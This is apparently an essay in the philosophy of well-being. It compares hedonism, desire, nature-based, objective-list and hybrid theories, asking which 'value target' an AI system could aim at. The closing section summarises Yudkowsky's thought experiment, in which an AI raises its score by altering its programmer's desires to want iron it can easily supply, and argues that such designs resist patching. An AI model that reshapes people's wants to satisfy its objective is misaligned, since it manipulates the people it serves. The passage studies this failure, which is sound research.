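Newborns are a useful test because they have very few of the attitudes adults have. A newborn has no plans or ideals and no opinion about how her life is going, but a day of warmth and milk is clearly better for her than a day of colic.

In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin uses newborns to argue against a family of theories about adults. Lin calls a theory sophisticated if it implies that nothing can benefit a person unless she relates to it in a mentally demanding way. One such theory holds that a thing is good for her only if she values it, which includes believing that it is good. Newborns have no such beliefs, so nothing could be good for them if the theory were true of them. Simple theories require only basic capacities. They include the plain desire theory and hedonism, which holds that a person's good consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. A list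 of goods that includes pleasure also counts as simple, even if other goods on the list demand more of a person. Lin classes Rosati's view of a person's good as sophisticated, along with those of several other philosophers.

The obvious defence is to apply sophisticated theories only to people with the necessary capacities. Lin grants for the sake of argument that different theories could be true of different people, and then considers a baby as he grows up. Suppose, for illustration, that he has 10 units of pleasure and 1 of pain every day, so his welfare is 9 according to hedonism. One day he becomes able to value things, but for a while he doesn't value anything, and his pleasures and pains stay the same. If the valuing theory applies from that day, his welfare drops from 9 to 0, though nothing in his life has got worse. Lin finds this incredible and concludes that the theory isn't true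 of adults either.

A subjectivist could reply that this never happens, because children acquire the ability to value things by coming to value something, such as a parent or a toy. That may be true, but if the child's first value is a slight one, his welfare still drops from 9 to almost nothing.

Davies (2020), in *In defence of welfare subjectivism*, argues that a person's welfare depends on her judgements about what is good or bad for her in itself, unless she cannot make such judgements, in which case it depends on her desires. Davies wants a more complex attitude than desire for adults because of a paradox that Ben Bradley described. If someone wants her life to go badly and it does, then on a desire theory getting what she wants makes it go better, so the theory may not determine how well off she is. Davies defends the use of two standards against Lin's objections, but anyone who switches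 standards has to explain why a child's satisfied desires should stop counting when she becomes able to judge.

Another option is to keep counting simple attitudes but give them less weight. If pleasure and pain count half as much once the child can value things, his welfare drops from 9 to 4.5. To prevent any drop, pleasure and pain must keep their full weight, and valuing must count in addition. But then adults also have a source of welfare that doesn't depend on what they value.

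This version of the argument does not apply to the plain desire theory, since a newborn may want milk. In *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017), Lin uses newborns to make a presumptive case against nearly every existing version of subjectivism. But even if pleasure makes a newborn's day good, desires may still be involved, depending on what pleasure is.

### Is pleasure a kind of wanting?

Hedonism easily explains what makes a good belong to someone, since a pleasure belongs to whoever feels it. It also seems to do well in the two tests. Suppose the twins, Ana and Bea, would get equal enjoyment from playing music once they started. Music then counts equally for both under a hedonist target, so the desire swap doesn't change the result, but the person swap does because Cleo finds music painful.

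Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, presents hedonists with a dilemma about what pleasure is. If an experience is pleasant when the person having it wants to be having it, the desire theory can explain why pleasure is good for her, because a pleasant experience gives her something she wants. If pleasure is instead a distinctive kind of feeling that has nothing to do with wanting, someone could have the feeling and be indifferent to it, and it is then unclear why the feeling would be good for her.

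A hedonist could answer that pleasure is a feeling that always attracts whoever has it, and that the attraction is a response to the pleasure's goodness rather than its source. Examples can't easily settle this, because on this view nobody ever has the feeling without the attraction. Even the newborn who enjoys the milk also wants the enjoyment to continue, as far as anyone can tell.

If pleasure is a kind of wanting, then whether Ana would find a rehearsal pleasant depends on whether she would want the experience while having it. The desire swap changes a different desire, the one reflected in her rating of 2 for a career she isn't pursuing. People often dread a rehearsal and then love being there. A target consisting of her pleasures could therefore be independent of her present desires and still depend on desires she would have later.

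Some wants also seem to have little to do with anyone's good. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, separates wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, or being disposed to try to get it, from finding it genuinely attractive, and he counts only genuine attraction toward well-being. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on any radio he sees that is off. If the man finds nothing appealing about this, turning on radios doesn't seem to benefit him. Heathwood also describes a smoker who spends a month fighting constant cravings. All month he wants most of all not to smoke, and he succeeds, so a plain desire theory seems to imply that he had a good month, even though he would never want to repeat it. Ana's rating of 8 for the office job could be mostly a resolution to earn a steady wage, in which case the job would do much less for her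 on Heathwood's theory than the rating suggests.

Hedonism faces a different objection from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that could give people any experiences they liked without the events themselves. Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, recommends comparing two lives that feel exactly the same. Suppose Ana plays to real audiences and has real friends in one life, and in the other she only seems to. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for her, which is hard to believe. A hedonist can reply that people prefer the real life because real friends are usually a more reliable source of pleasure, and that this preference persists even when the example rules out any difference in pleasure. Lin concludes that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't refute it. That seems fair, and it suggests that what happens to a person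 may matter as well as what she feels.

### Whose nature sets the standard?

Richard Kraut thinks that what is good for a person, like what is good for an oak tree or a dog, is what suits a thing of that kind. *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2017) sets out and criticises this theory. Kraut holds that living things flourish by developing the powers characteristic of their kind. In humans, these are "cognitive, affective, sensory, and social powers", as well as physical ones, and a flourishing person enjoys using them.

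Playing the violin uses all of these powers, so Kraut can explain why it would be good for Ana without asking whether she wants to play. The same explanation applies to Bea. The desire swap matters only if Ana's reluctance would stop her enjoying music once she was playing again. The result for Cleo depends on whether the standard comes from the species or from the individual.

If the species sets the standard, a treatment that restored the ordinary human powers Cleo lost to illness would be good for her. But this standard gives Ana little guidance about her career, since few people are professional violinists and office work also uses cognitive and social powers. If Ana's individual nature sets the standard, her exceptional ear counts strongly in favour of music. But an individual standard changes with the individual. Once Cleo has lost her musical powers, nothing in her present nature makes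 music good for her, so it is hard to explain why losing them was bad for her. Comparing Cleo with her earlier self might explain it, but that comparison isn't available for an infant born without a sense of pitch.

The two standards may work better together. The species could determine which general powers matter, such as thinking, feeling and living with others, while Ana's own talents and history determine how she can best exercise them. This target would include some form of social life for all three women, but a concert career only for the twins.

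That still leaves the question of which human powers count. Aristotle thought that the human good lies in using reason well, because reason is distinctively human. Van Weelden replies that deliberate cruelty may be distinctively human too, and that discovering rational extraterrestrials wouldn't make reasoning any less good for people. Thomas Hurka counts the powers that are essential to human beings as living things, among which he includes theoretical and practical rationality and some physical capacities. But some human beings lack one or other form of rationality, and some animals may have both. Van Weelden suspects that philosophers choose these powers because they already have a plausible list of goods in mind.

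A defender of Kraut could leave the details open and say only that some general fact about human nature explains whatever is good for people. Van Weelden objects that the appeal to human nature then explains very little. He also warns that ideas about what makes someone a good example of a human being have often included prejudices about race, sex and disability. Even without those prejudices, being a good example of one's kind may differ from having a life that is good for oneself.

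Kraut's theory doesn't have to rank people this way. A gardener can learn what an oak needs by watching how oaks grow, without judging whether one oak is better than another. The comparison works well for food, safety and company, but less well for choices such as Ana's, because people can develop in many ways and watching them develop doesn't show which ways are worthwhile.

### The capacity to value and act

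Rosati and Theunissen connect a person's good with her ability to direct her own life or to value things. This ability, which Ana, Bea and Cleo all have, is part of a person's constitution rather than one of her present desires, so it could still make a good hers after her desires have changed.

Some things are good for anyone with this ability. Such a person needs to stay alive, to understand her options and have more than one, and not to be dominated by other people. A target that included these conditions would survive both swaps. But the conditions don't make music better for Ana than the office job. To rank music higher, the theory has to take account of what she actually values, and then the result changes when Bea replaces her.

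One reply is that the capacity also bears on how a person's ends should arise. Van Weelden discusses a wife who, after years of abuse, has convinced herself that her greatest wish is for her husband to have his way in everything. Nobody stops her from pursuing this aim. Van Weelden thinks she would still be better off if her desires were more her own, even though she doesn't want this independence and might not enjoy it. Similarly, it could matter whether Ana chose office work after thinking about her exhaustion or because a bullying agent had destroyed her confidence. Her ratings could be the same in both cases, so a system that used only her ratings could not distinguish them.

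This gives the theory some content, but not enough to settle which career Ana should choose. Its supporters may be happy with that, since they think people should make such choices for themselves. On their view, the target protects Ana's ability to choose and then gives weight to whatever she chooses freely. So her present desires still determine much of the target, as long as she formed them in an acceptable way.

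Newborns are a harder case for this view because they can't yet direct their lives. One could say that a baby's good consists of whatever helps her become a person who can. That explains why food and affection are good for her, but not why a night of colic is bad for her if it has no effect on her development. The obvious explanation is that colic hurts, which doesn't depend on whether she will ever direct her own life.

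### Goods that benefit everyone

According to an objective list theory, certain things are good for anyone who has them, whether or not she wants them. For the list, Van Weelden suggests friendship and other close relationships, virtue, achievement, knowledge, autonomy and pleasure.

Heathwood argues that goods such as friends and knowledge may only seem objective. Nearly everyone wants them, so the desire theory can explain why they benefit nearly everyone. If a rare person has no interest in them at all, Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that they don't benefit that person.

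Van Weelden responds with cases that are less strange. Jessica grew up in a fundamentalist household and believed that God created the world six thousand years ago. At college she learns that this is false, and she wishes she hadn't. She still plans to go home and teach Sunday school, so the knowledge will bring her only conflict and doubt. Van Weelden thinks the knowledge is good for her to some extent, even if she is worse off overall. In another case, Jill's family has taught her that love between women is sinful. She falls in love with Jacqueline and would take a potion to stop loving her if she could, but their relationship is warm, supportive and enjoyable.

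It's easier to believe that the relationship is good for Jill than that the knowledge is good for Jessica. But Jill's case is weaker evidence for an objective list. She enjoys being with Jacqueline and is presumably attracted to her in Heathwood's sense, so hedonists and desire theorists can both explain the benefit. Jessica's case removes enjoyment and most of the relevant desires, though she still values knowledge in the abstract. Some people will think her old belief was bad for her without thinking the new knowledge is good. Van Weelden considers this and finds it implausible that false beliefs about the nature of the world could be bad for someone if knowing the truth had no value for her. Many people would probably agree, but a committed desire theorist has no strong reason to.

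The same list applies to Ana, Bea and Cleo, although it doesn't lead to the same activities. Guy Fletcher, another philosopher of well-being, points out that some of the goods on such lists involve attitudes. Nobody can be a friend without caring about the other person, and an achievement requires a goal. If Ana doesn't care how well she plays, a successful concert may be less of an achievement for her than it would be for Bea. The desire swap then changes how much music would add to each twin's life, even though achievement is good for both regardless of their attitudes towards it.

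A list also invites the question that Regan raised about "good for". If friendship is good for everyone, Ana might matter only as one of the people who can receive it. Van Weelden considers two ways in which a list theorist could explain the connection with her. The first is to say that friendship is good for whoever has it and that no deeper explanation exists. The second is to say that friendship is good without qualification, so that everyone has reason to favour it, and that Ana's friendship is related to her in the right way. Fletcher describes that relation with three conditions:

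- The good requires Ana to exist.
- It can't continue without her.
- It couldn't occur without being hers.

Ana's friendship with Bea meets these conditions, and the Picasso in the comatose patient's room doesn't. But Teresa's courage in rescuing the children also meets them, so the theory implies that her courage was good for her. A list theorist can accept this and say that her injuries harmed her much more than her courage benefited her. That reply is plausible, but it is less clear that meeting the conditions explains why something benefits a person. The conditions show why the courage was Teresa's, but someone could still ask why having it made her better off.

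"Recipient" poorly describes someone who makes a friend or writes a poem, because these goods require her to care or to try. But on a list theory, her caring is only part of what friendship is and doesn't explain why friendship is good for her.

### How goods can differ without desires making the difference

People's goods seem to differ more than a single list suggests. The philosopher Mark Schroeder gives the example of Ronnie, who loves dancing, and Bradley, who hates it. If there will be dancing at a party, Ronnie has a reason to go and Bradley has a reason to stay away. Even many value realists, who think value exists independently of anyone's attitudes, accept that desires create the value in cases like this.

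Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, argues that a value can be tied to a particular person by their ability to notice, understand and engage with it, rather than by their desires. People differ in this ability, which she calls value-expertise and compares with ordinary expertise. In a professor's study, a janitor notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, a botanist notices rare orchids on the windowsill, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. All of those things are really there. In the same way, dancing could have a value that Ronnie can appreciate and Bradley can't. Bradley is missing something, but he hasn't made a mistake, just as a colour-blind person doesn't make a mistake merely by not seeing a colour.

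Kirwin thinks this fits the experience of acquiring a taste. When she came to like Mark Rothko's paintings, they seemed to her to have always had a depth she had failed to see. People might describe any new taste in this flattering way, but Kirwin doesn't. She used to enjoy art-house films and now prefers crime series, and she regards the change as a loss of patience and intellectual stamina. These experiences don't prove that value exists independently of attitudes, and she doesn't claim they do. She aims to show that realists can accept personal differences without treating desires as the source of value.

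Value-expertise comes from a person's constitution and history, such as acute hearing, upbringing and chance encounters, so it is a promising way to explain why music could be good for Ana and not for Cleo. But Kirwin writes about value and reasons, not about what is good for a person, so the explanation needs a further premise, perhaps that people benefit from engaging with values they can appreciate.

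The case of Ana and Bea is more difficult. Kirwin treats preferences as a form of value-expertise, so if Bea wants music more than Ana does, Bea may be able to see something in it that Ana no longer sees. Changing Ana's desire would then also change one of her abilities. Kirwin accepts that some reasons depend on attitudes in this sense. Ronnie's preference explains why he has a reason that Bradley lacks, but only because it lets him see the value of dancing, and that value ultimately supports the reason.

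The account works less well if Ana hears everything in a string quartet that Bea hears and still doesn't want to spend her life playing. Kirwin could say that office life has values of its own and that neither life has to be better than the other. Ana would then not be mistaken in choosing the job. But if she can appreciate both lives and neither is better, her preference seems to be what makes one of them right for her. A realist can reply that Ana's preference only guides her choice between things that are already good and doesn't create their value. But that role is enough to make an AI's value target change when Bea replaces Ana.

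More expertise could not always remove such differences either. Kirwin suspects that learning to love opera would weaken her socialist commitments, because fully appreciating opera requires immersion in a bourgeois world. If she is right, people can appreciate some values only if they have partly lost sight of others, so no one person could appreciate them all.

### When either caring or value is enough

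Most hybrid theories of well-being require both a favourable attitude and something worth favouring. Robert Adams and Shelly Kagan, for example, hold that well-being consists in enjoying excellent things.

Van Weelden thinks that these theories leave out too much. On his Disjunctive Hybrid Theory, a thing is good for a person in itself if and only if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. She cares about it sufficiently and in the right way.
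2. It has the right kind of value independently of her attitudes.

The first condition covers a hobby that has no special value apart from someone's devotion to it. The second covers Jessica's unwelcome knowledge. Van Weelden counts only desires that are stable, lasting and part of how a person sees herself, but he doesn't correct them for information the person lacks.

The earlier scores for the three women help to compare the two kinds of hybrid. Suppose that their present desires measure how much they care about an option, and that the capacity scores measure the value it would have for them independently of their attitudes. A theory that requires both caring and independent value could use the lower of the two scores, while one on which either is enough could add them. These are only simple ways of modelling the theories. The office job's score is given before music's.

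| How the theory combines the scores | Ana | Bea | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required: take the lower score | 5 / 2 | 2 / 8 | 5 / 1 |
| Either is enough: add the scores | 13 / 11 | 7 / 17 | 13 / 3 |

Both versions change in both swaps. They differ most when one of the conditions fails completely. If Ana stopped caring about music, music's score would fall to 0 in the first row but only to 9 in the second. Van Weelden's restriction on desires could also change the result. If only 3 of Ana's 8 points for the job reflected a settled concern and the rest came from tiredness, the job would score 8 on the disjunctive theory, and music would rank first with 11.

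The ranking also depends on how much weight caring has. If a point of caring is worth less than two-thirds of a point of independent value, music becomes better for Ana than the job.

Van Weelden doesn't think any general rule fixes such weights. He rejects the idea that independent value always comes first, because a person's most important desire could surely outweigh a tiny flaw in what she wants. He also rejects a fixed limit on how good a life with little pleasure can be, since a tiny change in pleasure could then matter more than any amount of friendship. Otherwise, he would decide case by case. Bradley objects that a list of goods without a way of weighing them isn't really a theory. Van Weelden answers that the truth about well-being may just be complicated. He may be right, but someone would still have to give an AI system a way to make these comparisons, and Ana's result depends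 on it.

Another consequence is that the same thing can be both good and bad for someone. Van Weelden imagines that David has longed to gloat over a business rival's ruin and finally does. The gloating is good for David because he cares about it deeply, but it is also vicious, and Van Weelden thinks vice is bad for people. Kagan finds it unacceptable that a single feature of a thing could be both good and bad for a person. Van Weelden replies that this would be absurd only if the gloating were both good and bad for David overall. This seems to answer Kagan, although many people will doubt that the gloating does David any good.

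The caring condition also has trouble with selfless people. It can exclude the traveller's passing wish for a stranger's recovery, because that wish isn't central to his life. But Teresa's wish to help children is settled and central to her life, so under the condition their rescue benefits her, even though she wanted it for their sake. Van Weelden could again say that her injuries outweigh the benefit, but Barrett's distinction between wanting something for one's own sake and wanting it for someone else's explains her sacrifice more naturally.

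If a target leaves out present desires, only the second condition remains. The capacity scores then favour music for Ana, but the theory needs pleasure, human powers or some other ground to explain why those scores measure what is good for her. A newborn is already in this position, since she has no settled concerns. Of the goods on Van Weelden's list, she can have pleasure and perhaps the beginnings of a close relationship, but not yet achievement, virtue or autonomy.

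## The objection that a person's good must engage her

Suppose a system leaves Ana's present desires out of its value target, concludes that music is good for her and helps her return to performing. She plays as well as ever, but nothing about it appeals to her, and no further information or practice would change that. Playing then hardly seems good for her in itself. Many philosophers think a theory of a person's good should rule out such cases, and they often cite a passage by Railton.

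Railton (1986), in *Facts and Values*, sets moral and aesthetic value aside and asks what an individual's good consists in. He holds that something is intrinsically valuable for a person only if it connects with what she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. Denying this requirement, now called the alienation constraint, would in his view give an "intolerably alienated conception" of her good. According to Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists all want to satisfy the constraint, but there is little agreement about what it requires.

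### The argument against ignoring desires

The constraint gives critics an argument against targets that ignore what people want:

1. A thing is good for a person in itself only if it has the right connection with what engages her or would engage her.
2. A target that ignores her desires can include things that lack this connection.
3. So a target that ignores her desires can be wrong about what is good for her.

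The first premise covers only intrinsic goods, so Lonnie's clear liquids don't have to appeal to him. An objectivist can accept the premise, because it states a condition that goods must meet, and meeting it may not be what makes them good. Every prime number above 2 is odd, but being odd doesn't make a number prime. Similarly, everything good for Ana might be able to engage her even if her engagement weren't the source of its value.

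Whether the second premise is true depends on the target. A target that consists of Ana's pleasures doesn't depend on her present desires, but it can't include anything she is completely indifferent to, whereas a target that consists of her knowledge can.

"Connection" must also mean the same thing in both premises. If it means a present desire, the second premise is obviously true, but the first is implausible, because people often love things they had never thought of wanting. If it means only that some human being could like the thing, the first premise is easy to accept, but hardly any serious proposal violates the constraint. The argument needs a version that is believable and still rules out some proposals.

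### Five versions of the constraint

| What the constraint requires | Does it require present desires? | Theories that readily meet it |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the thing now | Yes | Present-desire theories |
| She would want it if she were informed | Not a desire for that thing, but her present ends affect the result | Full-information theories |
| She could come to care about it | No | Theories based on her own capacities |
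| Beings of her kind can care about it | No | Kraut's theory and most objective lists |
| Having it already involves engagement | No, although the engagement may itself be a desire | Hedonism and lists of goods such as friendship |

Hybrid theories that require a pro-attitude can meet even the strictest version of this objection, but they face a problem when people lack the attitude. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* concerns this problem. For example, a hybrid theory that requires a present desire for friendship has to deny that friendship benefits anyone without that desire.

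Asking only that Ana could come to care about something has the opposite problem, because with enough pressure, or the right drug, she could probably come to care about almost anything. The version that refers to her kind leaves out the person whose good is in question. Human beings can love music, but Cleo finds it painful, and Railton's worry was about a good that fails to engage the person it belongs to.

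### Rosati on the conditions that count

If Ana's possible reactions matter, a theory has to say under which conditions. Rosati proposes two requirements in her 1996 paper *Internalism and the Good for a Person*. Internalism here is the view that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it.

- There are conditions under which Ana, thinking about her actual situation as someone about to enter it, would care about the thing for her actual self.
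- Those conditions are ones whose results Ana would care about when thinking in ordinary good circumstances. She is awake and calm, nobody has drugged or hypnotised her, and she isn't overlooking information she could easily get.

The second requirement stops a philosopher from choosing whatever conditions give the answer they want. A hypnotist could make Ana care deeply about filing, but that reaction doesn't count if Ana, thinking calmly, sees no reason to take an interest in what her hypnotised self would want. Likewise, full information counts only if she would take an interest in what her informed self would want for her.

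Rosati's proposal relies less on Ana's present desires but still depends on her present outlook. She doesn't have to want music now, and swapping her career preferences with Bea's wouldn't necessarily change which conditions count. However, someone who trusted prophecy more than evidence might accept different conditions. Lin's objection to sophisticated theories also applies to Rosati's proposal.

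Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, treats this as the most influential formulation of internalism about a person's good, but notes that critics have raised important objections to the arguments for it. She offers no direct argument for internalism. In her view, people who find it compelling are rarely persuaded by the supposed counterexamples, and the conflict between the two sides' intuitions may be impossible to resolve. That is a reason to be cautious about using the constraint to refute anyone.

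### Engagement without valuing

Fanciullo thinks the usual reading of Railton requires the wrong attitude. On that reading, which Dale Dorsey formulated, a thing is good for someone only if she values it. Fanciullo imagines a person who spends her life eating, dancing, reading and playing, and enjoys it all, but doesn't value enjoyment. If valuing is necessary, her enjoyment makes her life no better than one spent staring at a wall. Cats and dogs, like Lin's newborns, would have no good.

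Fanciullo contrasts this person with Ann, who has a tedious and meaningless job, a manipulative family, and a religion that shames her. She doesn't value these things, and nothing connected with them appeals to her at all. He thinks a theory implying that they are good for her would be alienating in the sense that worried Railton.

Being motivated isn't enough to avoid this. Ann goes to her pointless meetings, so something moves her to go, just as something moves Quinn's man to turn on radios. Fanciullo therefore requires a positive feeling, such as enjoyment, liking or a desire that includes real attraction. He calls this affective engagement, and his constraint is

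x is intrinsically good for p only if p's having x involves p's affective engagement

The feeling through which a person's good engages her doesn't have to be about that good. A hedonist, for example, doesn't have to show that people enjoy their enjoyment. Similarly, friendship can be good for someone who doesn't value friendship, provided that she feels affection and joy in the company of her friends.

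Hedonism easily meets the requirement that a person's good engage her. Desire theories meet it if they count only desires that involve feeling, as Heathwood's does. Objective-list theories may have to drop some items. Play, friendship and happiness can stay, but Fanciullo would remove religion and knowledge, because a person can practise a religion or know a trivial fact without any positive feeling. Guy Fletcher's list of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue seems to meet the requirement.

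This version lets a target leave out present desires, since Ana may love rehearsing once she starts even if she doesn't want to now. But Ann's case supports this version less than it seems to. Her family is manipulative and her religion demeans her, so perhaps they do her no good because they are bad examples of family and religion, regardless of how she feels about them. A fairer test would be someone who felt unmoved by a kind family or worthwhile work. Van Weelden's Jessica, who wishes she hadn't learned the true age of the world, comes closer, and people disagree about her case.

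In a cleaner example from Hawkins, Samia writes for a newspaper because she needs the money. Writing gives her no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and seems to her to have no value. Nothing in the description implies that her articles are bad or that her editor bullies her, yet it is very hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for her now.

### Before and after she has it

Hawkins applies the constraint only to goods that someone already has, not to goods that she could have. While Samia is a writer, writing is intrinsically good for her only if she responds to it positively or has a continuing positive attitude towards it. Hawkins allows for continuing attitudes because people don't stop valuing their friends whenever they think about something else. For goods that a person doesn't know she has, it is enough that she would respond positively if she knew.

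A person's engagement can come after the choice. Hawkins points out that the best continuation of someone's life may require new skills, different goals or changes in herself, and that she may not recognise the choice that leads there as a good one. Music could therefore be a good choice for Ana even if hearing about it today doesn't move her, as long as she would respond to it once it was part of her life.

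This version seems the most useful for a value target, because a target mostly concerns what a system should bring about. Applying it requires a forecast of Ana's response instead of a report of her wishes. But it can't be a complete account of her good, because filing would also meet the condition if a drug made Ana love it. The constraint only excludes candidates, so a theory needs something else to explain why Ana's response to music should count for more than her drugged response to filing.

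### Desirable rather than desired

Objectivists have tried to explain how a good can be connected with a person who doesn't want it. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, starts from Sidgwick's distinction between what people desire and what they have reason to desire. He thinks that the items on an objective list are good because they are desirable, and he gives five conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for desirability:

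- Most people want the thing most of the time.
- Most people who have it welcome and enjoy it, even if they didn't want it beforehand.
- The satisfaction lasts.
- People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
- People miss it deeply when they lose it, even if they took little notice of it before.

Reichlin thinks friendship, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health meet these conditions, but revenge doesn't, because the satisfaction is brief. He treats desires as evidence of value, not its source, and that evidence is poor when people badly want something but are regularly disappointed when they get it.

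Reichlin answers the alienation objection by predicting that shy people who avoid friendship will usually come to want it once someone has persuaded them to try it. Friendship is therefore connected to their attitudes before they want any friends. He thinks this answer is better than pointing out that friendship itself includes pro-attitudes, such as wanting a friend to be happy. Someone can drift into a friendship and want the friend to be happy without ever having wanted a friendship.

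The prediction is plausible, and it answers the objection for most people. But suppose that 95 of every 100 people who try friendship come to care about it. That is an excellent reason to encourage a shy person to try it, but it doesn't explain why friendship is good for the other five, whom the objection is about. Reichlin admits that some people may go on feeling alienated, and says that a good is no less good because a reasonable person refuses to accept it. For those five people, this reply restates objectivism without defending it.

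It is also unclear what desirability explains. If being desirable consists in meeting the five conditions, a thing's value depends on what people in general want, enjoy and miss. Swapping Ana's desires with Bea's would not change the target, but changing everyone's attitudes could. If the conditions are only evidence of desirability, something else must make friendship good. Reichlin says that desirability rests on basic features of human nature, such as our being social animals. That is reasonable, but then human nature explains most of why friendship is good, and the account has the same difficulties as Kraut's theory with individuals who are unlike most of their species.

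Reichlin's example of health counts against the stricter versions of the constraint. People rarely feel anything about being healthy until they fall ill. Fanciullo's condition seems to rule out unnoticed health as an intrinsic good, whereas Hawkins's can allow it, provided that a healthy person would be glad of her health if she thought about it.

Richard Arneson's example of Samantha is less troublesome for Reichlin. Samantha loves someone who loves her in return, but she has no positive attitude towards this love. Reichlin replies that if she doesn't endorse the relationship at all, she can't deeply love the other person. That may be right about love, but the same reply wouldn't work for knowledge, which people can have without endorsing anything.

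### A proof about helium

What a person ought to do may not have to engage her in the same way. In one thought experiment in metaethics, philosophers discover that everyone should produce as much helium as possible. This "should" takes every consideration into account, and the moral reasons to produce helium outweigh all others. People follow the proof perfectly and know everything about helium, but helium still appeals to no one. A few conscientious people start producing it because it is the right thing to do, without ever seeing what makes it worth doing.

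Philosophers who think that facts about what people should do are independent of human concerns, and needn't motivate those who understand them, have to allow that this could happen. Others agree that these facts are independent of human concerns but think they would motivate anyone who fully understood them. They can reject the story, but then they have to explain how understanding a fact could change the motivations of any mind. A third group thinks that what someone should do depends on what she would care about if she understood everything. On this view the proof must contain a mistake, but it also seems to follow that a machine that cares only about paperclips should make paperclips.

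It is an open question whether there could be a demand that engages no one. Railton treats morality differently from a person's good. Metapsychology quotes his view that moral imperatives can apply to a rational agent who has no reason to obey them.

It would be much stranger for the philosophers to claim to have proved that making helium is *good for* Ana, although nothing about it could ever appeal to her. It is hard to see what she would gain, even if the universe would be better with more helium. Someone can therefore accept an alienation constraint on a person's good and still believe in duties that engage nobody. This affects the choice of a value target. If a proof that people ought to make helium were sound, a system that aimed at whatever people ought to do would have to make it, but a system that aimed only at their good would not.

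However, the helium case gives little support to the stricter versions of the constraint. Nobody in the story can care about helium, so even the version that refers to what human beings can care about excludes it. Many people love music, including Bea, and the helium case can't show whether music has to appeal to Ana to be good for her.

### A patient who wants nothing

The differences between the versions matter in cases of severe depression. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, begins with the writer Andrew Solomon, who had dreamed all his life of publishing a novel but felt "nullity" when his first one appeared to good reviews. Tully distinguishes the loss of wanting from the loss of liking. Some depressed people expect no enjoyment from an activity but still enjoy it when they do it, while others neither expect enjoyment nor feel it.

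Tully argues that a person can lose all her desires. His evidence is the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's account of concentration camp prisoners who lay on their bunks, ignored meals and no longer responded to threats or punishment. A simple desire theory seems to imply that freedom wouldn't have been good for them and that a beating didn't make them worse off. Tully calls these conclusions absurd.

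Imagine Nora, a patient who wants nothing and enjoys nothing. A friend sits with her every evening, and a treatment might restore her. If a good must be something she wants now, the friend's company isn't good for her. A desire theorist can still recommend the treatment, because Nora would have desires afterwards and could satisfy them. But this explains only why recovery would lead to something better, not why her present state is so bad. And an AI that served only her present desires would have no reason to call a doctor.

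Some desire theorists deny that patients like Nora have lost their desires. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, rejects the assumption that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength, so someone who can't get out of bed may still want a great deal. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, argues that the problem arises only when a depressed person has no feelings at all, and that this weakens the objection. These replies probably cover many real patients, but not Nora as described. Spaid (2020) also argues that desire theories fail even for depressed people who still want a little.

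Asking what a patient would want if she were informed helps only in some cases of depression. A patient who no longer wants things but can still enjoy them wrongly predicts that she won't, and learning that she would enjoy an evening with a friend might revive her interest. Nora correctly predicts that she wouldn't enjoy it at present. Richard Brandt calls his test for rational desires "cognitive psychotherapy", but as Loeb describes it, it consists of criticism and correction by facts and logic, which could leave Nora's depression untouched. An advisor who wasn't depressed would surely want her to recover. Rosati's calm conditions might exclude depression, as they exclude drugs and hypnosis, but that would require explaining why depression distorts Nora's outlook instead of being part of it. The obvious explanation, that depression is bad for her, assumes what the test was supposed to establish.

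If it is enough that Nora could come to care about her friend's company, the result depends on how much change "could" allows. That change might require a cure that exists today, or one that researchers will discover in ten years. It would be odd if a laboratory's success changed whether this evening's visit was good for her. Asking instead what human beings in general can care about avoids that oddity and gives the same answer for curable and incurable patients. But it implies that the visit may benefit Nora in itself while she feels nothing, which is the kind of claim that made people want a constraint.

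On Fanciullo's and Hawkins's versions, the visit isn't intrinsically good for Nora tonight. It may still be useful, by preserving a friendship she will enjoy later, and treatment is worth having because it would make such goods possible again. That seems the most believable conclusion about a patient who may recover. The constraint covers only what is good for her, so her apathy could still be bad for her, although Tully thinks it would be strange if good and bad had unrelated explanations.

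A patient who had permanently lost the capacity for feeling would be a harder case for Fanciullo's view. He doubts that anything could be good or bad for a being without that capacity, which is close to the conclusion Tully found absurd in desire theories. Relatives who kept visiting such a patient might disagree with him, or they might visit out of love without believing that it did her any good.

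## Systems that can change what people want or what they are

A treatment that brought back Nora's feelings would give her new desires and make new things good for her, and few people would object. But a system that could restore a patient's desires could also replace a healthy person's. If its target changes with what people want, it has a reason to replace their desires with ones that are easier to satisfy.

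### "Do what I want"

Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) describes a hypothetical programmer who builds an AI and tells it to do what the programmer wants. The AI scores possible worlds by what the programmer wants, how strongly they want it, and how much of it exists.

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| The programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

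At first the programmer wants X, which is hard to make. The AI can score 60 instead of 20 by making the programmer want Y and then producing plenty of it. Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable. Nothing has gone wrong by the AI's own standard, because the programmer strongly wants iron and has lots of it.

Yudkowsky doesn't think engineers can patch this design. If the AI ignored the strength of desires, it would still do best by making the programmer want something it could supply with near certainty. If engineers forbade it to modify the programmer, it couldn't talk to the programmer, since talking to people changes them. And if they ruled out particular kinds of modification, a very intelligent system would look for others.

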